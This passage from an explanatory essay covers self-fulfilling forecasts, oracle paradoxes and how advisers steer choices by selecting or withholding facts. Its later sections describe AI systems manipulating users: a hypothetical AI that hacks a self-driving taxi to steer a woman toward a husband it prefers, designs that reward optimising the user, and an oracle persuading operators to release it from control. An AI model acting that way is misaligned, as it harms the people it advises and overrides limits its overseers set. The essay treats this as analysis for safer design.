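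The innkeeper's corrections get closer and closer to 0.5, but the proof doesn't require them to converge. If *R*(*x*) were 1 − *x*, they would alternate between 0.76 and 0.24 forever, but 0.5 would still be correct.

To find the correct forecast, the adviser has to know *R*, which is response knowledge written as a function. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) points out that this includes knowing how far people will believe him. A correct forecast can therefore exist without anybody being able to find it. Suppose half of the travellers ignore the notice, and 76 per cent of those cross as usual. Then *R*(*x*), the share who cross when he forecasts *x*, is 0.78 − 0.3*x*, and the correct forecast is 0.6. If he posted 0.5, 63 per cent would cross.

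Others have doubted that the theorem applies to many real cases. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) cites Henshel (1995) as an example of critics who think continuous reactions are socially unrealistic. If a village has five travellers, exactly half of them can't cross the pass. The innkeeper could avoid this problem by forecasting an average over many days. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless forecasters use only a very narrow class of data.

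### When several forecasts would come true

Now suppose the path is wide and lonely, so travellers go only if they expect company. The share who cross is 0.1 if the innkeeper posts a share below 0.3, and 0.9 if he posts one above 0.7. In between, *R* rises in a straight line, so *R*(*x*) = 2*x* − 0.5. There are now three correct forecasts, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9.

The innkeeper wants guests, so he posts 10 per cent every morning, and 90 per cent of the travellers stay in the village. If the innkeeper on the far side controlled the notice, he could post 90 per cent every morning, and his forecasts would always be correct too.

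Scepticism protected the traveller from an adviser who picked his facts, but it helps her little here. Even if she knows exactly why he chose 10 per cent, she will be almost alone on the path if the others believe the notice. She wanted to avoid that, and could do so only by persuading enough of the others to ignore the notice too.

Palacio-Vera calls people who follow the crowd, such as depositors in a bank run, "trackers", and people who go against it "hermits". If everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, the forecaster can pick the outcome by announcing it, so he can make a correct public forecast even when he couldn't have made a correct private one. He can't pick the outcome this way when there are enough hermits, as in a traffic jam.

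*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) raises the same problem for AI systems that make forecasts. If people trade on a model's stock-price predictions, a prediction that the market will fall can cause a sell-off and so come true. Readers might refuse to act on a forecast that looked disastrous, but this would only favour futures that look good to the people reading about them. It might not even do that, because each shareholder may have good reason to sell once the forecast is out. (Developers could ask instead for forecasts made as if nobody would read them, an idea that belongs with other ways of keeping an adviser from using the outcome.)

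A forecaster may also prefer one correct forecast to another even if he doesn't care who stays at the inn. Suppose his penalty for each traveller is the squared difference between his forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the traveller crosses and 0 if he stays. His average penalty is 0.09 if he posts 0.1 or 0.9, but 0.25 if he posts 0.5, which is equally correct. Every other forecast he could post, even an incorrect one, has a lower average penalty than 0.5.

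In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves more generally that a forecaster's predictions can match the outcomes on every check and still have as large an error as the worst rule he might have used instead. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, a forecaster who affects outcomes can do well either by learning how people behave now or by pushing them towards behaviour that is easier to predict. They call the second "steering", and a forecaster who only wants a good score has a reason to do it.

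### A person who does the opposite

Suppose next that the forecast is about one traveller, who does the opposite of whatever anyone tells her she will do. If the adviser tells her she will cross, she stays at home, and if he tells her she will stay, she crosses, so neither forecast is correct. The 1954 theorem doesn't apply because the outcome jumps between staying and crossing.

Philosophers call this the paradox of predictability and associate it with Michael Scriven. It rests on four premises:

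1. Everything she does follows from earlier facts and the laws of nature.
2. Someone who knew all of these, and could calculate fast enough, could work out what she will do.
3. Whatever he can work out, he can tell her before she acts.
4. She will do the opposite of whatever he tells her.

If all four premises were true, he could tell her something that was both correct and false, so at least one of them is false. Human choices could still follow the laws of nature, as the first premise says. An engineer could wire a lamp to light up when someone types "off" and go dark when someone types "on". Nobody can type in a correct forecast of this lamp, even though its wiring determines what it does.

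The third premise is the weak one. The forecaster's announcement is among the earlier facts that affect what she does, so he can't finish his calculation until he has settled what to tell her. If he is going to tell her that she will cross, he can write "she will stay at home" on a slip of paper and give it to the cook, and that forecast will be correct. He can therefore make a correct forecast, although the paradox shows that he can't announce one to her.

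In a harder version, she tries to work out the secret forecast by copying his calculation. But his calculation has to include hers, so each of them needs the other's answer first. In a discussion of *The Unexpected Clanging*, an online post about a predictor who tries to make people's estimates wrong, one reader proposed beating the predictor by simulating him. Another replied that the predictor has more computing power. If so, she would run out of time before finishing the simulation. Other readers suggested using a quantum random number generator, whose output no predictor could foresee. But if she let a fair generator decide whether she crosses, he could correctly announce a 50 per cent chance that she will.

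Perdomo shows that a forecaster who is allowed to randomise can cope with sudden jumps too. Suppose the contrary traveller crosses if he puts her chance of crossing below one half, and otherwise stays. He could toss a coin each day to decide whether to announce 0.49 or 0.51. She would cross on about half of the days, so his forecasts would be right on average, and they would pass any check too coarse to distinguish 0.49 from 0.51. They would also be useless, since anyone who looked at the exact number could tell what she was about to do.

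The contrary traveller may think that she is harder to control than other people. That depends on whether the forecaster has to be truthful.

| Traveller | Told she will cross | Told she will stay | Correct forecasts he can announce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores forecasts and wants to go | Crosses | Crosses | One |
| Does whatever he forecasts | Crosses | Stays | Two |
| Does the opposite | Stays | Crosses | None |

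A truthful forecaster can completely control an obedient traveller, who does whatever is predicted, but can't announce any prediction to a contrary one, who would do the opposite and make it false. A forecaster who is willing to lie and knows which kind of traveller he is advising can control both equally well, by telling the obedient one what he wants them to do and the contrary one the reverse.

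### Whether a forecast can guide a choice

A correct forecast of her own future might seem to be the most useful thing an adviser could give the traveller. Leong, in *Oracle predictions don't apply to non-existent worlds*, uses a betting problem described by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith to show how it can mislead her. The Yankees beat the Red Sox in 90 per cent of their games, and she has to bet on one of them:

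| | Yankees win | Red Sox win |
|---|---|---|
| Bets on the Yankees | +1 | −2 |
| Bets on the Red Sox | −1 | +2 |

Before a bettor places her bet, an oracle who is never wrong tells her whether she will win. If he says she will win, betting on the Red Sox seems better, because she would win 2 instead of 1. If he says she will lose, it still seems better, because she would lose 1 instead of 2. So she always bets on the Red Sox and loses an average of 0.7 per game, whereas she would have gained an average of 0.7 by always betting on the Yankees.

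Leong thinks her mistake is to treat the forecast as true whichever team she backs. The oracle knows how she will react to his forecast, and it has to be true only given that reaction. If the Yankees are going to win and he tells her she will lose, this is true because she is about to back the Red Sox. If she were someone who would back the Yankees after hearing it, he couldn't have told her that. For some people, he has no true forecast to give. If the Yankees are going to win, and she would back the Red Sox when told she will win and the Yankees when told she will lose, both forecasts would be false.

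One reader of the post suggested that nobody can base a choice on anything an oracle tells them, and another that information about "just the path taken" is no use. Vladimir Nesov gave a counterexample. If the oracle tells someone that her taxi will arrive in one minute, she should get her coat. The taxi is coming whether or not she gets the coat, so she has learned something about both options. She would learn much less from hearing that she will get her coat in time.

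Nesov also pointed out that the listener usually doesn't know which of her options a forecast covers. He thought she might have to assume that it holds for every option she considers, even though she will take only one. Leong conceded that someone could set up the problem that way, and another reader described a case where that would be right. If somebody promised to fix the game so that she won whichever team she backed, she should bet on the Red Sox. The fixer gives her conditional knowledge rather than the forecast knowledge she gets from the oracle.

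### Gallow's lessons

Gallow reaches similar conclusions using causal decision theory, in which an option's value depends on what it would cause. He draws four lessons for people who hear from an oracle.

A choice can give someone good news without doing any good. Suppose it is Christmas Eve, and there are two wrapped presents, one for you and one for your sister. One contains a toy and the other a lump of coal. You have a decorative sticker, and the oracle tells you that whichever present you put it on will be the one with the toy. The sticker can't move the toy, even though the oracle's statement makes it tempting to put the sticker on your own present. A friend who could see inside the presents would think it silly to pay to place the sticker.

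Gallow's second lesson is that people should hold fixed whatever doesn't depend on their choice. How a coin lands doesn't depend on whether someone bets on it, so learning that it will land tails is a good reason to refuse a bet on heads.

His third concerns facts that *do* depend on the choice. A pauper is about to go into battle, with a 10 per cent chance of surviving without armour and a 90 per cent chance with it. The armour would cost his life savings. An oracle tells him that he will survive, so he may conclude that he doesn't need it. But if he is going to buy the armour, it is probably the reason he will survive.

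Suppose he values surviving at 10 and keeping his savings at 1, and let *q* be his probability that he will buy the armour. Buying it is then worth 9 + *q*, and not buying it is worth 11 − 9*q*. On this calculation, he should buy it if he is more than 20 per cent sure that he will, and shouldn't if he is less sure. Gallow thinks it is a flaw in the theory that its advice depends on what the person expects to do, and argues that the flaw is an old one, which also appears in cases with no oracle.

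Finally, good reasoning can undo a person's knowledge of what she will do. If an oracle tells you that you will take $1 when you could have $100, you should still take the $100. If you do, the oracle was wrong or you misheard. If you don't, you can't excuse yourself by saying you knew you would take the $1, because that choice was not inevitable.

Other philosophers disagree about such cases. Stern imagines that smoking causes cancer by blackening the lungs, and that an oracle tells a would-be smoker her lungs will blacken. He thinks she may as well smoke, since she already knows the result. Gallow considers a version in which almost nothing except smoking blackens lungs. The would-be smoker then knows that her lungs will blacken, but not that they would blacken if she didn't smoke. Deciding not to smoke would give her evidence that the oracle was mistaken.

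Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, makes a related distinction between what is certain and what a person can't affect. Someone with a genetic condition may have a 30 per cent chance of a fatal illness whatever she does, so the outcome is uncertain but she can't affect it. Someone who is told by a close friend she trusts that she will adopt a child can be certain that she will, but she still has to decide, and she will do so by thinking about the child, not the forecast. So a traveller's belief that she will stay at home tonight doesn't give her a reason to stay.

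### Foreseeing a disaster without being able to prevent it

Now suppose the adviser reads in tomorrow's newspaper that an avalanche caught the traveller on the pass. Can he use this to save her?

This report, like the one that she spent the night at home, already reflects whatever he will say to her today, so he can't use it to work out which warning would save her. He may say nothing, warn her and be ignored, or send her by another path that leads her into the avalanche. If he did save her, the report would have been false, and he would have been wrong to think he knew the outcome.

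He can still affect what happens. If he had hidden her boots, she might have lived, and the newspaper would have carried a different story. He can also act on what he knows by sending a rescue party, provided the report leaves open whether anyone dug her out.

What a person learns from a correct forecast depends on how she would react to it. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to cross a slope where there may be an avalanche, and an adviser who makes only correct forecasts tells her that she will be unhurt tonight. If she would cross after hearing this, he could say it only on a safe day, so she can cross with confidence. If she would stay at home, the forecast would be true on any day, so she learns nothing about the snow. If she would stay at home after hearing "an avalanche will catch you", that forecast would always be false, so he could never make it. A truthful adviser who only forecasts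 what will happen to her therefore can't give a warning that keeps her at home.

The guide who dug into the snow can warn her that the avalanche will catch her *if* she crosses. Real forecasters are usually in his position. They work from evidence about causes, such as the state of the snow, and much of that evidence stays true whatever their listeners do.

### Telling people that an AI has predicted them

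In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) tested whether people change their choices merely because they are told that an AI has predicted what they will do. They ran four online studies with 1,305 participants, using a version of Newcomb's problem, a philosophical puzzle.

Naito and Shirado offered participants two boxes. Box A held $1, Box B held either $3 or nothing, and participants could take both boxes or only Box B. Naito and Shirado told them that an AI had already predicted their choice, and that Box B held the $3 only if the AI had predicted they would take only Box B. They didn't reveal the prediction. Because the contents were already fixed, taking both boxes always paid $1 more than taking only Box B. In the comparison groups, a random device determined what Box B held. A further study used everyday stories instead of boxes, and its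 comparison condition involved no prediction.

| Gave up the sure gain | Comparison | AI prediction |
|---|---|---|
| First study (200 people) | 26.0% | 41.0% |
| Second study (601 people), no prior interaction | 15.3% | 45.0% |
| Second study, after interacting with the system | 15.3% | 42.0% |
| Everyday stories (303 people) | 10.6% | 26.7% |

Across the first two studies, the AI prediction multiplied the odds of giving up the dollar by 3.39 (95 per cent confidence interval 2.45 to 4.70). Naito and Shirado estimate that doing so cut earnings by between 10.7 and 42.9 per cent. The percentage is higher when Box B is empty, because the same lost dollar is a larger share of the total. Talking to the system first made no difference, even though the researchers had instructed the system, a GPT-4.1 chatbot, to make people feel understood and to end by telling them it knew what they would do next.

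In one of the stories, a company had already decided whether to hire a candidate, based on a prediction of whether she would interview elsewhere. She then had to accept or decline an interview with another firm. Declining couldn't affect the decision, but a company that convinced candidates it could predict their choices might still keep some from interviewing with its rivals. When a human expert rather than an AI made the predictions in these stories, people still gave up the sure gain in 36.6 per cent of choices.

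Naito and Shirado think that many people took only Box B because they treated their own choice as evidence of what the AI had predicted, but belief in the AI's accuracy can't be the whole explanation. If the AI is right with probability *p*, someone reasoning this way should expect 3*p* dollars from Box B alone and 4 − 3*p* from both boxes, so Box B alone is better only when *p* is above two-thirds. Participants in the second study put the AI's accuracy at about 62 per cent on average, which gives $1.86 for one box and $2.14 for both. Those who took one box also rated the AI about as accurate as those who took both. Some participants said they had tried to do the opposite of what the AI would expect, which would have left them with an empty box if they had guessed its prediction correctly.

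The remaining 201 people played five rounds and learned the result after each. For half of them, the supposed AI always predicted that they would take only Box B, and for the rest, that they would take both boxes. Among those predicted to take both, the share taking only Box B fell to 30.6 per cent by the last round, still twice the 15.3 per cent in the earlier random groups. The AI's accuracy across both groups rose from 50.7 to 59.2 per cent, although its predictions never changed. Naito and Shirado call this a self-fulfilling prophecy. It could also be ordinary learning, since people who kept finding Box B empty had a reason to start taking the dollar.

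None of these studies used a real prediction, and the stakes were a few dollars or, in the stories, imaginary. People might react more strongly to a system with a proven record. The participants never heard a forecast before choosing, so the results don't show how many would have done what it predicted and how many would have done the opposite.

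## Withholding the outcome from the decision-maker

An adviser who doesn't want his knowledge to settle the traveller's choice may decide never to tell her how it will turn out. A guide who knows for certain whether an avalanche is coming might say, "I won't tell you what will happen. I'll only talk about the path, and then it's up to you." That sounds as if it leaves the decision to her, but a short argument suggests otherwise:

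1. What he tells her depends on the outcome, because he knows it when he picks his words.
2. What she does depends on what he tells her.
3. So what she does depends on the outcome, by way of what he wants.

The guide can keep his promise without making either premise false. He has only promised to leave out one sentence.

The argument has a gap, because her choice can depend on his words, and his words on the outcome, without her choice depending on the outcome. Suppose he says one alarming thing on avalanche days and a different one on safe days, and she stays at home on both. He still decides what she does, since she would cross if he said nothing, but her choice is the same whatever the outcome. The conclusion follows only if what he says on avalanche days and what he says on safe days lead her to do different things.

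### Four ways of not telling her

In the earlier example of the ten people who came down from the pass and reported on the slope, a trusting traveller stays at home if she hears only two reports, both of danger, and crosses if she hears no reports. The guide has heard all ten reports and knows the outcome, but he never mentions the outcome.

Whether he is her friend or her enemy, the adviser tells her only true things and never tells her the outcome. With no adviser, her expected payoff would be 0.40. If he is her friend, he repeats two danger reports on avalanche days and says nothing on safe days. He almost always has two to repeat when an avalanche is coming, so her expected payoff is 0.70, the same as if he had told her the outcome. If he is her enemy, he says nothing on avalanche days and repeats two danger reports on safe days whenever he has them. She then walks into every avalanche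 and misses 90 per cent of the safe crossings, so her expected payoff is −0.23.

The guide could also give her only a recommendation, such as "stay at home". This suits the enemy even better, because he can tell her to stay on any day, whereas on about one safe day in ten he had too few danger reports to keep her in the village. If she takes him for a friend and obeys, her expected payoff falls to −0.30. A rule against lying wouldn't stop him, because an instruction is neither true nor false. But a real friend's recommendation reveals the outcome he is trying to withhold, because if she knows he says "stay" only on avalanche days, she knows an avalanche is coming.

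The effect of a guide's silence depends on when he keeps it. The enemy is silent on avalanche days and talks on safe ones, so he chooses his silence based on the outcome. (What a sceptical traveller could infer from it was covered earlier.) Only a guide who is silent every day keeps the outcome from influencing the traveller's decision through him. She then crosses, as she would have without him, which benefits the innkeeper on the far side.

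Finally, the guide could write his message before anyone knows about the snow. Suppose he prints a leaflet describing every death on the pass in the last hundred years. She gets the same leaflet every day, so she learns nothing from it about today. But if he knows that reading it will frighten her into staying at home, he settled her choice when he had it printed. The innkeeper also set the dial on his horn beforehand, but he was fixing a rule rather than a message, so whether the horn sounded still depended on the snow.

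| What she gets | What the withholding removes | What the adviser keeps |
|---|---|---|
| True facts chosen in the light of the outcome | The statement of the outcome | Any link between outcome and choice that his facts allow |
| A bare recommendation | The statement, and any reasons she could check | Any link he likes, if she obeys |
| Silence on every day | The link, and all his messages | Nothing, though he may like what she does by default |
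| A message fixed beforehand | The link | Whatever he can do by knowing how she responds |

### Information about the outcome and control over the choice

The last two rows remove something the first two leave in place, and information theory gives a way to measure it. Let *S* be the outcome (avalanche or not), *M* the message and *A* her choice. The mutual information between the outcome and her choice is

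*I*(*S*; *A*) = Σ *P*(*s*, *a*) log₂ [*P*(*s*, *a*) / (*P*(*s*)*P*(*a*))],

where the sum runs over every combination of outcome and choice. It measures how much an onlooker who sees only what she does learns, on average, about whether an avalanche is coming. The unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. With a 0.3 chance of an avalanche, the onlooker starts with about 0.88 bits of uncertainty, so her choice can't tell him more than that.

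A theorem called the data-processing inequality limits it further:

*I*(*S*; *A*) ≤ *I*(*S*; *M*).

The decision-maker's choice can't carry more information about the outcome than the adviser's message did, provided that, once the message is given, the outcome makes no further difference to what she is likely to do. If she also looks at the snow herself, this condition fails, and her choice can reflect things the adviser never told her.

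The proof writes the information that the message and the choice together carry about *S* in two ways. It equals *I*(*S*; *M*) plus whatever the choice adds once the message is known, and it also equals *I*(*S*; *A*) plus whatever the message adds once the choice is known. Under the condition, the choice adds nothing once the message is known, so *I*(*S*; *A*) equals *I*(*S*; *M*) minus what the message adds to the choice. That amount can't be negative, so *I*(*S*; *A*) can't exceed *I*(*S*; *M*).

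If a message carries no information about the outcome, neither does the decision-maker's choice. A leaflet that a guide prints in advance carries none. Withholding the outcome in this way may do little for her, though, as a comparison of several advisers shows. In the comparison, the traveller who hears the horn reasons correctly about it, and the other travellers trust what they hear.

| Adviser | Information in her choice (bits) | Days at home | Her expected payoff |
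|---|---|---|---|
| Friend giving bare recommendations | 0.88 | 30% | 0.70 |
| Enemy giving bare recommendations | 0.88 | 70% | −0.30 |
| Innkeeper with his horn | 0.28 | 60% | 0.40 |
| Innkeeper with ten reports | 0.04 | 93% | 0.07 |
| Innkeeper with a hundred reports | 0.00 | 100% | 0.00 |

The friend and the enemy get the same score because an onlooker who knew the enemy's habits could infer the outcome from her choice just as easily. The innkeeper gains more control over her as her choice reveals less about the outcome. With a hundred reports, he can find two that warn of danger on practically any morning, whatever the snow is like, so his message doesn't depend on the outcome and she never leaves.

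Measuring the adviser's control over her decision means keeping the snow conditions the same and changing what the adviser wants. Suppose a coin toss decides whether she gets her advice from this innkeeper or from his rival across the pass, who also hears a hundred reports but repeats only reassuring ones. She stays if the first advises her and crosses if the rival does, so her choice carries one full bit of information about who advised her and none about the avalanche.

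A sceptical traveller who knows that the innkeeper shows two danger reports every morning ignores them and crosses. Cutting the link between the reports and the outcome therefore frees someone who knows the link is gone and reasons correctly. It doesn't help a trusting traveller. It may also fail if the message changes the traveller's tastes, since a vivid account of suffocating under snow can make her care more about avoiding an avalanche without making her think one is more likely.

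### Interim results in clinical trials

Drug trials have long relied on this kind of withholding. While a trial is running, somebody has to check the results so far in case the drug is harming people, but the company paying for the trial (the sponsor) generally shouldn't see them. Sponsors therefore often set up an independent data monitoring committee, which studies the results and recommends continuing, changing or stopping the trial. The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) recommends that only the committee and the statisticians who prepare its reports see results that compare the treatment groups. The guidance counts results as revealed even if the report calls the groups only "A" and "B".

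Withholding interim results from doctors and patients is meant to protect the trial. FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), a draft of an international guideline, warns that if they heard halfway through that a drug's effect looked small, they might mistake this for reliable evidence that it doesn't work. Fewer patients would join, more would drop out or stop taking the drug, and the finished trial might not give a clear answer.

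So the committee usually gives the sponsor only a recommendation. Its report can be a single sentence saying that the trial should continue as designed, which is the most common recommendation. But a sponsor who knows the stopping rules can learn something even from that.

Suppose the sponsor thinks the drug has an even chance of working, and the committee will stop the trial early if the results are excellent. That would happen in 30 per cent of trials if the drug works and 1 per cent if it doesn't. "Continue" then has a likelihood ratio of 0.70/0.99, which lowers the sponsor's estimate from 50 to about 41 per cent. Suppose the committee also stops when the drug looks hopeless, which would end 5 per cent of trials if the drug works and 40 per cent if it doesn't. The committee now continues 65 per cent of the time if the drug works and 59 per cent if it doesn't, so "continue" raises the estimate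 from 50 to about 52 per cent. With these numbers the two rules almost cancel out, and the sponsor learns very little.

A change to the trial can reveal far more. Some designs let the committee enlarge the trial according to how strong the drug's effect looks so far. FDA warns that anyone who knows the formula and the new number of patients can calculate that effect. It suggests rules under which a wide range of results leads to the same change, for example by allowing only a few possible sizes. The data-processing inequality explains why this helps. If the trial can have only two sizes, announcing the size reveals at most one bit of information about the effect, however precisely the committee has measured it. Sponsors can also keep the formula in a confidential document, or tell hospitals only that the trial still needs patients.

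None of this reduces the committee's influence over whether the trial continues. The sponsor makes the final decision, but it generally hasn't seen the results when the committee recommends continuing. If the committee recommends stopping early, the international draft allows it to share key results so that the sponsor can decide, but the sponsor sees them only because the committee made that recommendation. To guard against abuse of this position, FDA wants members to have no significant financial ties to the sponsor beyond their pay for serving, and no part in running the trial. The sponsor should also write down in advance the rules it expects the committee to follow. These rules still leave room for judgement, since the international draft generally recommends letting the committee continue a trial that has met the criteria for futility.

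### Whether she should prefer not to know

If an adviser can steer the traveller's decision so much by leaving things out, perhaps the traveller should refuse to listen. Good's theorem about free information does not always rule this out, because it holds only for someone who will use the information correctly.

The trusting traveller averages 0.07 if she listens to the innkeeper with ten reports, but gets 0.40 if she covers her ears. If she knows this about herself, she has a good reason to cover them. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow mention an earlier proof by John Geanakoplos that the theorem can fail for people who take signals at face value, forget things or indulge in wishful thinking.

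The traveller may only suspect that she will react badly. Neth argues in *Rational Aversion to Information* that a person who is unsure she will update correctly can be rationally required to turn down free and relevant information. Suppose an honest report of whether the snow has cracks would raise the traveller's expected payoff from 0.4 to 0.5 if she used it properly, but there is a chance *r* that any talk of snow will make her panic and stay at home. Her expected payoff with the report is then 0.5(1 − *r*), so she should refuse it if *r* is above 0.2.

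Ahmed and Salow argue that the theorem can fail even for people with none of these weaknesses. One of their cases is a clock with a single hand, no markings and 60 possible positions. A glance tells you where the hand is only to within one position. You can bet that the position is odd or that it is even, and either bet costs 60 cents and pays $1 if you are right. Without looking, you would expect to lose 10 cents on either, so you refuse both.

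Suppose you look, and the hand is at 53. Your glance tells you only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of these are even, so you put the chance of an even number at two-thirds, bet on even and lose your 60 cents. The same thing happens wherever the hand is, and you know this in advance, so you shouldn't look.

Your eyes aren't sharp enough to tell you exactly which positions a glance has left open. If they were, you could work out that a glance leaving 52 to 54 means the hand is at 53. Good's proof assumes that the things you might learn never overlap, but here they do. A traveller trying to read a guide's face may have a similar problem, because she can't say exactly which expression she saw.

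A more practical objection is that a glance would make the middle position seem more likely than its neighbours. Ahmed and Salow reply that, if the bets are suitably priced, looking still misleads you as long as each neighbour keeps a probability above 0.25. If the middle position gets 0.8, looking helps. They argue that nobody should have to settle how human sight works before accepting advice as plain as "look before you leap", and they don't claim to know how it works themselves.

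Their other case concerns attitudes to risk. Somebody draws a number from 1 to 100, and the prizes are in millions of dollars:

| Gamble | 1 | 2 to 11 | 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Most people prefer A to B, but prefer D, a certain million, to C. A person with these preferences might have the chance to learn, before choosing, whether the number is above 11. If it is, A pays the same as B, and C the same as D, so the news makes no difference. If it isn't, A is now the same gamble as C, and B the same as D, so she can't go on preferring both A and D. In at least one of the two choices, the only difference the news can make is to make her willing to take the option she now thinks worse, so she would rather not hear it. Standard decision theory forbids such preferences, and Ahmed and Salow don't take a side on whether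 it is right to do so.

They propose a replacement for "look before you leap", which is to make your act depend on the answer to a question whenever you can do so freely. The traveller's question is whether an avalanche is coming, and there are four ways her choice could depend on the answer:

| Plan | Her expected payoff | Who wants it |
|---|---|---|
| Always cross | 0.4 | The innkeeper on the far side |
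| Always stay | 0 | The innkeeper in the village |
| Cross only if it is safe | 0.7 | Her friend |
| Cross only if an avalanche is coming | −0.3 | Her enemy |

The list includes the two plans that ignore the answer, so the best plan on the list is at least as good as the best she could do without the answer. This proof assumes very little about how she weighs risks.

The traveller doesn't have to learn the answer either. In Ahmed and Salow's example, a gambler programs a computer to place a bet according to what a coin is made of, which the gambler may never find out. The traveller could pay for a gate that a sensor locks on avalanche days. Even if she were bad at probability and easily frightened, the gate would still get her 0.7. If she has a guide lock the gate instead of a sensor, she has to trust him to follow her plan, because her enemy could offer to do the same and then lock it on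 the wrong days.

An adviser who withholds the outcome to protect the decision-maker's freedom is wrong about what threatens it. The decision-maker would be glad for her choice to depend on the outcome, as long as it does so in the way she wants.

### When influence is help and when it is manipulation

An adviser who carries out the plan the decision-maker would have picked seems to be helping her, even if he chooses which facts she hears. One way to test whether he really is helping is to ask whether her choice would follow her aims if they were different.

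Suppose she were a film-maker who wanted to shoot an avalanche from a safe hut on the pass, so that going up was worthwhile only on avalanche days. Her friend would start sending her up on those days. The village innkeeper would still keep her at home. If her reason for going were so strong that it took a probability of 0.9 to stop her, he would repeat five danger reports instead of two. Her enemy would respond to her new aim, but by sending her up on the safe days. So her choice has to change in her favour when her aims change, not just change.

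The cautious guide, who counted the loss from an avalanche at double her figure, is an intermediate case, because her aims still influence what she does but his influence it too much. On days when he put the risk at 0.4, he warned her, although she would have wanted to cross. He would let her go on those days only if a safe crossing became valuable enough to her to outweigh his doubled figure for the loss.

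One could also ask whether her choice would change if the adviser had different aims. A change would not be enough to show manipulation, because the same could be true of the friend's advice. If the friend owned an inn with an empty room, he could keep her at home as easily as the innkeeper does. The comparison shows how much she depends on his goodwill, but whether he has served her depends on how he uses his position.

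In the online post *Superintelligence Can't Solve the Problem of Deciding What You'll Do*, Vladimir Nesov asks instead whose decision it is. He argues that an AI far more capable than any person might predict someone perfectly but still couldn't make her decisions for her, just as the laws of physics don't make them for her now. If the AI showed her a proof of what she was going to do, she could do something else. If it manipulated her strongly enough to override her, she would no longer be there to decide, because something else would have taken her place.

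Several readers thought this missed the danger. They argued that an AI determines what someone does if it can predict her response to each input, work backwards from a target response and supply the input that produces it. One compared this to boiling a kettle, where nobody controls each movement of the water but whoever lights the gas controls whether it boils. Another granted that her decisions would still be her own, but said this would not help her much if they always served somebody else's goals.

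The example of the innkeeper's guest supports the readers' view. Nothing overrides her judgment. She hears two true reports, thinks about them in her usual way and stays at home, as the innkeeper knew she would. Nesov replied that an adviser who sees only how someone reacts to one contrived input hasn't seen the person herself, because who she is includes how she would respond to all the other inputs. That is a reasonable account of what belongs to her. The guest's responses to all 1,024 selections the innkeeper could have made are her own, but he decided which response she would give. Nesov accepts that a full account would need to say which inputs an outsider may use without distorting her, and he only sketches such an account.

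Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, considers a message a problem if it leads the listener into what she would regard as an error, or away from where careful deliberation would have taken her. On a morning with five reports of each kind, the innkeeper's two danger reports are a problem by this standard, because they raise her estimate to 0.63 when all ten would have left it at 0.30. A friend who knows that an avalanche is coming and repeats the same two reports also hides the other eight, but he moves her estimate towards the truth, so his message doesn't lead her into an error.

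Christiano thinks an AI assistant as capable as the manipulator could recognise harmful messages. A manipulator who picks the most effective of many drafts has to estimate what each will do, and the assistant can make the same estimates. But he recognises that nobody has defined ideal deliberation, and that the assistant sees only the message that arrived, so it may not know whether this was typical of what an honest person would have said or the most persuasive of a hundred drafts. He expects a manipulator to give himself away over time, because the errors keep pushing in the same direction. That would help someone who talks to the same adviser every day more than it would help a traveller who crosses the pass once.

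One of Nesov's readers described a case that is hard to judge using any of these ideas. An AI wants to help a woman find the best possible husband. Without ever recommending anyone, it waits until she and a suitable man are both looking for someone and in the right mood, then hacks a self-driving taxi to bump into her car so that the two meet. The reader thought this was mostly a more elaborate version of a friend seating two people together at dinner, which he would call helping if the friend did it well.

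The taxi goes beyond steering as defined here because it changes her circumstances as well as what she knows, but the AI could have got the same result by mentioning a party. Either way, the AI withholds both the outcome and the fact that it is advising her. Her choice follows her aims, because the AI would have arranged a different accident if she had wanted a different sort of husband. She falls in love for her own reasons, and Nesov could say that the decision is hers. She makes no error that would count under Christiano's standard, and she might be grateful if she ever found out what the AI had done.

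But suppose she would have been equally happy with any of five men in the city, and the AI preferred one of them for reasons of its own. Her aims don't favour any of the five, so changing her aims can't reveal what the AI did. She would have married whichever man it chose, and afterwards she would sincerely say that she wanted him and none of the others.

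## Keeping the adviser from using the outcome

The woman whose husband the AI picked could not have found out that it had steered her, so it may be easier to prevent steering by changing the adviser than by relying on people to detect it. The people who build an AI adviser can decide what it aims for, which messages it can send and what information it gets, whereas a traveller has no control over what an innkeeper wants or knows.

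### Aims that depend on the user

An adviser can have a reason to steer people even if nobody meant to give it one. Eliezer Yudkowsky explains in *User maximization*, a wiki entry last edited in 2016, that if designers tell an AI to maximise a quantity that depends partly on what the user does, they have told it to optimise the user. His example is an AI that maximises the probability that it carries out the user's instructions, which it can do well by getting the user to give easier instructions.

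Suppose the village installs a machine to advise travellers and programs it to maximize their chance of getting through the day unhurt. For each message *m*, the machine predicts what the traveller would do, *c*(*m*), and how likely she would then be to get hurt. She is always safe at home, so it sends whatever message keeps her there, even when the pass is also safe. The machine therefore steers her as the innkeeper would, although its designers only wanted to protect her.

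The designers could prevent this by having her commit to a choice before the machine speaks. In Yudkowsky's terms, this would make her choice a constant outside the formula instead of a variable inside it. But the machine's advice would then be useless to her, because it couldn't change her choice.

Yudkowsky, in *User manipulation*, argues more broadly that an AI has a reason by default to influence its users whenever its goals depend on them. An AI whose only goal is accuracy can have such a reason too. On the lonely path, forecasts of 10, 50 and 90 per cent would all have come true, but a forecaster got a better score by posting 10 or 90 than 50, because people are easier to predict when nearly all of them do the same thing.

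### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a way to reward accuracy without rewarding influence. AI researchers use "oracle" for a system that only answers questions, and it can be wrong, unlike the oracles in the philosophers' puzzles. Armstrong and O'Rourke worried that a very capable one might talk its operators into releasing it from their control. They assumed the worst, which is that at least one message would succeed. Their "counterfactual oracle" handles each question as follows:

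1. The oracle writes down an answer.
2. A random device decides whether to erase it. This happens rarely, say one time in fifty, and the oracle can't predict when.
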